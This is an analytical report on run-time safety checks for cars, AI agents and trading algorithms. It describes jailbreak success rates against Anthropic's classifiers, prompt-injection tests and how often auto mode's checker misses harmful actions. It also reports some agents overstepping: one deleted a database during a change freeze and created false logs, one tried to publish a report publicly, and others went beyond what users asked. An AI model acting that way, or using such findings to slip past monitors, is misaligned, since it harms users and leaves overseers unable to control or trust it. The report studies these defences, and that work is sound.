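Suppose a human driver is following an automated car at 20 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres. The human driver needs 63 metres, so the gap must be at least 38 metres to avoid a crash. If the automated car brakes at only 3 m/s², a gap of about 7 metres is enough. A driver 20 metres (one second) behind would therefore hit the car in the first case but not in the second. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025), which examines what a remotely driven car should do when it loses its connection, likewise includes a reaction delay in its model of human drivers.

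The gentler stop takes 67 metres, so the backup would have to take over much earlier and interrupt the main controller more often. Gentle braking also can't stop the car in time when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. The monitor then has to weigh a likely collision in front against a possible one behind, which a rule based only on the distance ahead cannot do. People can be hurt in a rear-end crash even if the following driver is legally at fault.

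A stopped car can still be a serious hazard if it is just past a bend, on a railway crossing or in the path of an ambulance. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a backup plan that steers the car to the side of the road before stopping. This is safer where there is room to pull over, but a backup that does more is harder to verify, because the monitor must also check that the next lane and the roadside are clear.

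Bansal and colleagues try to make full stops less common. When their safety layer rejects an action, it reports which limit the action broke and requests another from the learned system. The layer overrides the learned system only if the new action also fails the check. The guarantee still holds under their assumptions, including that a verified safe action is always available. If the only such action is a full stop on a fast road, allowing a second attempt makes these stops less frequent, but each one is still as dangerous.

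### Which rules a layer can enforce

Even with perfect sensors and a perfect model, a run-time layer cannot enforce every rule. Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that the security rules a mechanism can enforce by watching a program as it runs are safety properties, meaning rules for which every violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone later. For example, a monitor can enforce "never send money to an unapproved account" by comparing each payment with the list of approved accounts and blocking the first that breaks the rule.

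By contrast, a monitor can never detect a violation of the rule "eventually send a receipt", because a program that has sent no receipt after an hour or a year could still send one tomorrow. Adding a deadline makes a violation detectable, but a monitor that can only block actions still can't make the program send the receipt. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) extended Schneider's theory by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe, such as the passing of a deadline.

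Ray applied the theory to AI agents that use tools such as email and payment systems. Suppose a layer must decide whether to allow each irreversible action before the agent takes it. The layer can enforce a rule without blocking agents that obey it only if the rule is a safety property and the layer can tell from the actions so far whether the agent has broken it. Ray's example of a rule that can't be enforced this way is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the layer allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the payment can't be undone. If it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. Holding the payment until the confirmation arrives would solve the problem, but some actions can't be delayed.

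Operators can often replace such a rule with an enforceable one. "Never make a second payment while the first is unconfirmed" limits the damage to one payment, though it doesn't guarantee a confirmation. Ray also shows that a layer can cap spending for each recipient and block all sending after the user withdraws access. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces rules of this type on AI agents, for example by permitting an action only after a required check.

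Rules can also become too complicated to check for mistakes. Ray proved that if a rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no program can tell for every set of rules whether those rules would ever block anything. Spending caps need only counters that go up, and software can analyse rules that use only these.

A run-time layer can enforce "never" rules more easily on software agents than on cars. Blocking an email leaves things as they were, so doing nothing never breaks such a rule. A car travelling at 20 m/s keeps moving if it does nothing, so it needs a backup controller, which a software agent often doesn't. But an agent that does nothing is useless, and a layer that only blocks actions can't enforce a rule such as "eventually finish the task".

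The guarantee also depends on the layer detecting violations. Checking an account number against a list is easy, but enforcing "Never email personal information to an unapproved recipient" requires judging what counts as personal information, which is usually left to a second AI model. The rule's logic is still sound, but the layer can now miss violations. If the model misses 5% of violations, independently each time, an agent that attempts 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

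## Do run-time checks reduce harmful outputs and actions of language models?

Developers use two kinds of run-time checks on language models. Classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into harmful and harmless, screen what users send and what the model writes back. Tool-call checkers inspect each command an agent issues, such as a refund or a file deletion, before it runs. Both have prevented most failures in some tests, though sometimes the model or agent also completed much less useful work.

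### Screening the text

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but some users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around it. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers as a separate layer of defence against jailbreaks. They are based on a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden content. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. A language model writes sample conversations of both kinds, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's message. The other scores the reply again each time the model adds a word or part of a word, and stops the reply once the score passes a threshold.

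Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 95%, from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. They also increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

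According to the research paper of the same name, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), every prompt in the test sought an answer to one of ten questions about chemical weapons, and the researchers discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. The 86% therefore describes attacks that they had already screened for effectiveness. They also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks in their jailbreak dataset as their limits on false alarms allowed, so the 4.4% may be slightly too low. However, the result held for attacks that used techniques missing from the training data. The increase in false alarms was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so it affects students and chemists more than the average user.

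An earlier prototype shows how much the miss rate depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, none of 183 people found a single approach that got full answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less computation and works in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing. It screens all traffic, adds almost no computation, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the message that prompted it. The final score combines the scores from both stages. Because the first stage only passes cases on, it can raise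 many false alarms without annoying users.

The researchers paid people to attack four designs and compared the results. They classed a finding as "high-risk" when a single method of attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk findings | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
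|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system is clearly cheaper, adding only about 1% to the cost of running the model according to Anthropic, but the improvement in safety is less certain. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk findings on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The four designs also guarded different models, and the target questions changed. The study has no figure for the same attacks without the layer, so it can't be used to calculate how much harm the new system prevents.

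The final design refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% that the 2025 design refused when the researchers reran it. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, measured from the original 0.38%. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% counts all the traffic that the layer flagged, so it includes any justified refusals.

Defences that do well on fixed tests do worse against people who adapt to them. In Anthropic's week-long public trial of the 2025 classifiers, four participants got past the classifiers on all eight forbidden questions after the first five days.

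### One cancelled booking

A harmful tool call can look ordinary. Suppose an airline refunds its cheapest tickets only within 24 hours of purchase. A customer who bought one last week tells the airline's AI agent that they bought it this morning, and asks to cancel it. The agent accepts this and calls the cancellation tool, which checks only that the booking exists. The tool would cancel the ticket without an error, and the agent would report success.

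A rule-checker between the agent and the tool works in three steps.

1. **Trigger.** The agent calls the cancellation tool with the booking number. The rule applies to that tool, so the checker holds the call.
2. **Condition.** The checker looks up the fare, purchase time, insurance and flights already taken in the airline's database. It finds a week-old ticket with no insurance.
3. **Response.** The checker rejects the call and sends the agent the reason. The booking stays as it was, and the agent can explain the policy to the customer or look for another solution.

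Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a rule enforced by a checker that never reads the customer's story, so the story can't affect the result. In one task, a customer lies about the time to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the rule handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without it in at most one of 16.

That was one of 50 tasks in a simulated airline service desk. Reddy and colleagues wrote four rules, called gates, covering cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers and changes to records that the agent had not yet read. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o mini, a small older model. Without the gates, the model completed 29.6% of runs correctly, and in 78% of the failures no tool had reported an error. With the gates, it completed 42.0% correctly. A repeat with 15 new runs per task showed nearly the same rise, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

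Blocking actions raised the success rate because the benchmark grades each run by the final state of the database, so a single forbidden cancellation fails the whole task. The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The small rise in the other 24 could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, as the probability of completing a task correctly five times in a row, averaged over the tasks, rose from 8% to 26%.

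The gates varied a lot in accuracy. Judged against a correct solution to the task, the cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while the baggage gate was right 2 times out of 42. Almost all of the gain came from the cancellation gate. Even correct blocks didn't always help. In one task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five runs.

With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. In a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden actions, gates made no clear difference. A company that controls its own tools can therefore build the rule into the tool instead of adding a separate checker.

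### Stepping in before the rule is broken

Checking one call at a time works for a cancellation, but some harm builds up through steps that are each safe on their own. A household robot may turn on the stove, then leave the kitchen to fetch a parcel, and the danger grows the longer it stays away. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) write in *ProbGuard* that AgentSpec, a language for writing run-time rules for agents, would typically step in only when the robot was about to break a rule or had just done so. Their own system tries to predict the violation before that point.

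ProbGuard records practice runs and describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often each combination of facts was followed by each of the others. From those counts it calculates the probability that the robot will stay safe, given its current state. If that probability is 86% and the operator has set a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard intervenes. It can stop the task or warn the agent and let it make a new plan.

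Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini. The last column of the table divides unsafe outcomes by completed tasks.

| Setting | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed | Unsafe outcomes per 100 completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | 68 |
| Stop if chance of staying safe is below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% | 60 |
| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% | 52 |
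| Stop below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% | 26 |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% | 25 |
| Warn below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% | 29 |

ProbGuard's strictest setting reduced unsafe outcomes by 93.6%, but it also reduced completed tasks by 82%. Much of the safety came from doing less, since stopping runs at random until only 10.4% of tasks were completed would also have lowered unsafe outcomes to about 7%. Per completed task, the strictest setting reduced unsafe outcomes by 64% and the warning by 57%. The warning is the better choice for most purposes because it keeps four-fifths of the completed tasks. An operator might still prefer the strictest setting where one unsafe outcome could burn down a house.

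Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a simulated car that does not use a language model. At the 30% threshold, it raised no false alarms in safe runs, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. At 50%, its false-alarm rate was 75%.

ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens than AgentSpec because it stopped doomed runs earlier, but this doesn't show which system prevented more unsafe outcomes. Wang and colleagues add that people have to write AgentSpec's rules by hand for each kind of task, and that rules written by a language model may be incomplete or wrong. But ProbGuard also needs an expert to define what counts as unsafe and choose the facts it tracks.

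### When a second model judges the action

An airline can list the conditions for a refund, but nobody can list every harmful command that a coding agent might run, because whether a command is harmful often depends on what the user wanted. Deleting a branch of code is fine if the user asked for it, but harmful if a colleague was still working on it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model judges the riskier tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files, or editing those inside the project, needs no check. For other calls, the second model first quickly answers yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the call, it reasons at length before deciding. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a call. After three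 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

The quick pass alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and the full check had a rate of 0.4%. The full check missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the long-run miss rate could be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

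Run-time checks miss a much larger share of harmful actions when the danger is less clear. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the checker missed 11% of obviously dangerous commands. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that used tasks such as cleaning up old branches or restarting a service, with requests that varied in how specific they were. The checker missed 115 of 142 harmful actions (81%) and blocked 20% of the harmless ones.

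The figures for actions that reached the second model imply that it missed 64 of the 115. The other 51 never reached it because Claude Code allows actions of that type without a check, so a better second model would not have stopped them. Part of the gap between 17% and 81% may also come from the labels, since another Claude model, with some human checking, labelled which actions the user had authorised, the same judgement that the second model has difficulty making.

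The alternative to auto mode is usually a person clicking "approve", and people do this badly. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. But real users approve 97% of requests, which suggests that few of them read each one closely. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still go through.

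### Why the test figures don't carry over to ordinary use

Harmful actions are far more common in these tests than in ordinary work. More than half the actions in the stress test were harmful, as were 41% of the unmonitored household runs. If one in 1,000 tool calls in real use were harmful, auto mode's published error rates imply that only about one in six blocked calls would actually be harmful, because harmless calls would be so much more common. The benefit also depends on the mix of tasks. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, the gates raised success by 12.4 percentage points across all 50 tasks, but by 30 points on eight tasks rich in forbidden actions.

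Developers also often tailor a check to the tasks or cases on which they test it. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the airline's policy and evaluated them on the same tasks throughout, so the repeat run tested the effect of chance but not of new situations. ProbGuard was tested on the same household tasks it had learned from. It learned from 30 practice runs of each task, but its statistical guarantee would have required between 530 and 100,000 runs. Anthropic tuned auto mode's quick pass on the same 52 cases that it used to measure misses.

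Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the checker. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the second set are good evidence that the repair worked beyond the examples that prompted it, though all the attacks were artificial.

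Data from real use are scarce. The best available come from Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm. The agent had done something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

That is a 62% reduction among flagged sessions. The reduction among all sessions could be very different. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, making it slightly more common with the checker. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic could resolve both problems by randomly assigning the mode for some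 new users and counting serious harm per session, or per thousand commands, since auto-mode sessions tend to run longer.

Individual cases also provide evidence, though they don't show how often run-time checks prevent harm. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

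### Should safety sit in the model or around it?

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, argue that developers should enforce agent safety in the run-time layer instead of treating it mainly as a matter of training. Training rewards behaviour that people seem to prefer, which is only a proxy for safe behaviour, and it covers a limited set of examples. It is also a single line of defence, and users have repeatedly got past it. A permission rule applies even in situations that nobody trained for, and when someone gets round it, the failure is visible and engineers can often fix it within hours.

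They also want the layer to check finished work. If a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug, the layer should rerun the tests before accepting the claim. Only two of the 12 agent systems they examined had documented checks of this kind.

Ng and colleagues' main evidence is a survey of 52 incidents between 2016 and January 2026. In one, a coding agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes and then created false logs. They judged that a working run-time layer could have fully prevented 40 of the incidents and limited 11 more. But they judged the incidents afterwards, when they already knew which action to block. They did not count how many harmless actions the same rules would have blocked, or how many of the incidents better training would have prevented. The survey is therefore much stronger evidence for having a run-time layer than for preferring one to training.

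One objection is that rules are never complete. An agent that can write and run programs usually has many ways to do the same thing. Auto mode has more than 20 default blocking rules, and it ignores user permissions that would let the agent run any code. Anthropic concedes that its list of such permissions will inevitably have gaps.

Another problem is that many rules depend on meaning, so checking them involves trusting a second trained model, which can also make mistakes. Ray shows that, for any given miss rate, the information available about an action sets a minimum false-alarm rate, which additional software using the same information cannot lower. Blocking also changes what the agent tries next, so a checker's score on recorded actions may not predict its performance in use.

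Ng and colleagues accept that some open-ended tasks have no standard that software can check, and propose that a person approve any irreversible action in those tasks. That leaves the hardest decisions to people, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Fewer and clearer requests might help, since users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual commands.

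Two comparisons measure the contribution of training more directly, with opposite results. In the first, Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of the prompts from their prototype's trial, which succeeded 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced that to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%, so the classifiers accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The prototype refused too much to be practical, but a later version had an even lower success rate while refusing about 1.7% of traffic.

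The other comparison concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Against the latest Claude models, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded without a run-time check and none succeeded with auto mode, so the check had almost nothing to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded without a check and 5.8% with OpenAI's own check. The Claude models with no check did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol with one, which suggests that training can matter more than a run-time check. Anthropic commissioned the test, but the attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, which should if anything have made them more effective against Claude.

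How much a run-time layer helps therefore depends on how often the model still fails without it. If training cuts the success rate of attacks from 20% to 0.1%, a layer that stops 95% of the rest prevents only about one more success in 1,000 attempts. But a developer rarely knows in advance which kinds of request the training has failed to cover, and the chemical-weapons prompts show that a well-trained model can still be vulnerable to some kinds. Neither comparison included a run-time layer around a model without safety training, a combination a developer would need to test before relying on the layer alone.

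## How are trading algorithms tested and restrained, and has it worked?

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, has required tests, pre-trade controls and a kill switch for trading algorithms since January 2018. The UK kept it after leaving the EU. In the US, the market access rule has since 2011 required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Evidence on how well these restraints work comes mainly from regulators' reviews, two expensive failures and a decade of research on trading halts.

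### From the first test to the yearly review

The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) sets out what RTS 6 requires of a firm before and after it releases a trading algorithm, such as one that sells a large holding of shares in small pieces over a day.

The firm first runs a conformance test, which checks that the algorithm works with the exchange's system. If the exchange rejects an order, for example, the algorithm should record the rejection and not keep resending the order.

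Firms next test the algorithm in simulation, including under market stress. Some replay data from past crises, others invent scenarios, and some do both. As in driving simulations, replayed data doesn't react to the algorithm. If the algorithm sells 500,000 shares into a replayed crash, the recorded price doesn't move, though in a real market those sales might have deepened the fall. In 2018 the FCA praised firms that also used simulated markets to test whether an algorithm, combined with other trading, would make a disruption worse.

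When they release a new algorithm, many firms start with small pilot trades, which staff examine closely. A pilot order for 100 shares can reveal a wrong price or currency, but it can't show how the market would react to an order for 500,000.

RTS 6 specifies the types of pre-trade control but lets firms choose the settings, and the FCA found that the controls varied widely in sophistication.

| Control | Basic version | Stronger version |
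|---|---|---|
| Market and credit risk | One limit for all trading, all day | Separate limits for each share or 15-minute period |
| Order size and value | Fixed maximum for each client or strategy | Maximum that depends on the share's average daily volume |
| Number of messages | One cap for the day | Caps for each share or 15-minute period |
| Repeated orders | Count of repeats | Count of repeats and of rejected orders |
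| Price | Comparison with the current market price | Estimate of how far the order would move the price |

The settings matter a lot. A fixed maximum of 100,000 shares is a tiny fraction of a day's trading in a stock that trades tens of millions of shares daily, but it is ten days' trading in a stock that trades 10,000.

A limit on the size of each order doesn't limit the total. An algorithm with a maximum of $50,000 per order could send 10,000 orders of $40,000 each and buy $400 million of shares. The firm needs a limit on its total exposure, and the calculation has to include orders still waiting to trade. Suppose the limit is $10 million and the algorithm has bought $9 million of shares, with another $5 million of orders waiting at the exchange. A control that counts only completed trades would let it send more.

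Besides these controls and the kill switch, the firm needs a surveillance system that searches orders and trades for market abuse, such as spoofing. A trader who spoofs places orders intending to cancel them, to mislead others about supply or demand. The firm also has to assess its own compliance in a yearly validation report, which senior managers have to approve.

The US market access rule sets fewer requirements for testing and focuses on the orders that leave a broker's systems. A broker must have controls that are "reasonably designed" to stop orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or appear to be duplicates. It must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

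### Two reviews by the UK regulator

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade mainly with their own money. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, requested data and met the firms. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

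Testing was more uneven. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions. Firms that used an outside supplier's algorithms relied on the supplier's simulation, and some didn't understand well how the supplier had developed the algorithms. Some firms tested mainly whether an algorithm worked and considered misconduct more thoroughly only afterwards, through surveillance. At some of these firms, a few staff had to investigate a very large number of alerts.

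| | 2018 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Principal traders, investment banks and investment managers | Ten principal trading firms |
| Pre-trade controls | All firms had the main types, but quality varied greatly | Adequate at all ten |
| Deciding which changes need retesting | Firms had difficulty | Most had a clear definition |
| Records of testing | Often poor | Some firms still lacked formal procedures |
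| Misconduct | Some firms considered it only after trading | Some firms considered it mainly after trading |
| Harm to markets or clients | Not measured | Not measured |

The FCA concluded that self-assessments had improved since 2018 and that governance had matured. Part of the apparent improvement could come from the choice of firms, because the two reviews covered different kinds. Principal trading firms depend on their algorithms for their income and may always have controlled them better than an investment manager that uses a few.

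Ten firms is also a small sample. Even if the FCA had chosen them at random, finding adequate controls at all ten would be compatible with inadequate controls at up to 26% of all such firms. And except where it says "all", the FCA uses words such as "some" and "many" instead of giving counts, so a reader can't tell whether two firms or five had weak simulation.

To show that the controls reduce harm, the FCA would need to compare how many erroneous orders per million reached the market at firms with stronger and weaker controls. Its follow-up was light. It required two firms to attest that they were making progress, and by September 2025 it had sent no further data requests, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

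### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of one faulty software installation. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

Knight's order router took customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The router still contained a function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight's engineers moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

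In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The engineers meant to delete the old Power Peg function, and they reused its flag to switch on the new one. They installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

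When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

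The phased release didn't help, probably because orders carrying the flag only began to arrive when the exchange's programme opened. Until then, the eighth server would have looked like the other seven.

Knight had almost an hour and a half's warning of the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

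Several run-time controls could have stopped the orders within seconds. One would have compared the number of shares leaving the router with the number customers had ordered. Another was a limit on total exposure. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the system that sent orders. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight's main risk monitor depended on a person watching it, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

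Knight also capped how far an order's limit price could be from the market price, but the cap didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which let incoming orders switch on Power Peg there too. They had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

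The market access rule had applied to Knight for a year. In its assessment, the firm had listed its existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that it complied. It hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC also criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to earlier accidents. In October 2011, one of its desks had mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

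### Citigroup, 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had far more controls than Knight, and those controls blocked most of a mistaken order. On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the one for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the trader had created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

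The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through the firm's systems.

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits blocked part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading algorithm's system didn't accept some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Orders began to trade, and controls then suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
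| Orders stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup's systems therefore stopped $255 billion, or 57% of the basket, before the algorithm began to trade. The $7 billion was stopped partly by luck, because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. The firm sold $1.4 billion of the remaining $189 billion before the trader cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after trading began. That was 0.3% of the mistaken basket, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

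The sales coincided with a sharp fall in European markets. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two UK regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

The controls prevented less than 99.7% of the harm, because Citigroup could never have found buyers for $444 billion of shares in a morning. The algorithm's ordinary design also prevented much of the harm by spreading sales over the day to match normal trading volume. An algorithm that sold everything at once could have done much more damage before anyone noticed.

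The trader overrode the warnings because the order looked right. The field the trader checked should have shown the basket's value, but a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, almost exactly the figure the trader expected.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all" without reading the whole list. One warning was for the total value of the basket, but it didn't include the value because of the missing market data. A last window did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

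A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but the firm had never introduced one in London. The London system's hard limit was $2 billion per stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could be worth almost $700 billion without exceeding it.

Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change for two years. On the day, the control suspended only eight orders, fewer than it would have at 5%.

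Human monitoring also failed. The team that normally watched the algorithm was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff called other desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large UK banks and investment firms, a third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The trader found the mistake first, after noticing the desk's risk figures were wrong.

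The PRA also faulted Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. The tests therefore couldn't show what would happen to an absurdly large basket on its way to the exchange. The PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. That May, staff had received alerts in order of arrival rather than size, and a badly handled order cost the firm $2.7 million.

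Within two weeks of the 2022 incident, Citigroup set a hard limit of $4 billion per basket, lowered the limit per stock to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%. These changes would have blocked the $444 billion basket. But $4 billion is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a smaller typing error could pass the basket limit. The firm would then depend on its other limits and on a person reading the warnings.

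### Price bands for single stocks

Exchanges also have run-time checks that don't depend on any one firm's controls. US exchanges introduced them after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place within 20 minutes at prices at least 60% away from the securities' starting prices. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

Their first solution was a circuit breaker, which stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013, they replaced it with price bands under a plan called Limit Up-Limit Down. Moise and Flaherty (2017), two economists at the SEC, describe the design in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*.

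1. A central system averages a stock's trade prices over the past five minutes. This average becomes the new reference price whenever it has moved at least 1% from the old one.
2. For most large stocks, the bands are 5% above and below the reference price, and for most smaller ones 10%. If the reference price of a large stock is $100, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105.
3. If sellers' best offer drops to $95 and no buyer is bidding that much, the stock enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. Trading returns to normal if buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 or the sellers withdraw them.
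4. Otherwise the exchange pauses trading for five minutes and reopens with an auction.

The 15 seconds are meant to distinguish a brief shortage of buyers from real news about the company. More than 90% of limit states end within five seconds.

Because the bands follow the price, they do little against a steady fall. A stock that loses 2% every five minutes would stay inside its bands and still be down about 21% after an hour. *Limit Up–Limit Down*, an assessment of the rule, concludes that it works against wild price swings but not against fast, orderly movements that a manipulator starts, for example by spoofing.

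### Did the bands work?

One way to measure success is to count large price reversals, in which a price jumps and soon returns. A reversal suggests that the jump came from an error or a lack of buyers or sellers rather than news. In *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017), also at the SEC, found that large reversals were less frequent with the bands than before there were any single-stock limits. They also found some evidence that the bands worked better than the first circuit breakers, but this result varied with the method.

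The first comparison is encouraging, but the earlier period included the flash crash. The regulator already had circuit breakers and was deciding whether to replace them, so the second comparison is more relevant to its decision, but the evidence there was less certain.

Moise and Flaherty's study shows how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Cancelled trades, their measure of erroneous trades, fell significantly in large stocks from April to August 2013, when the bands applied only to those stocks. But they also fell in small stocks, which had no bands yet, so something else probably caused at least part of the decline. Once the bands covered all stocks, cancelled trades were more frequent than under the old circuit breakers, and Moise and Flaherty found no overall reduction. Trading pauses became rarer in large stocks and more common in small ones.

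The exchanges' own assessment was more favourable, partly because it was based on the number of days on which a stock had at least six cancelled trades. Such days became rarer. Both results can be true if the bands prevented some of the worst days but not the scattered errors.

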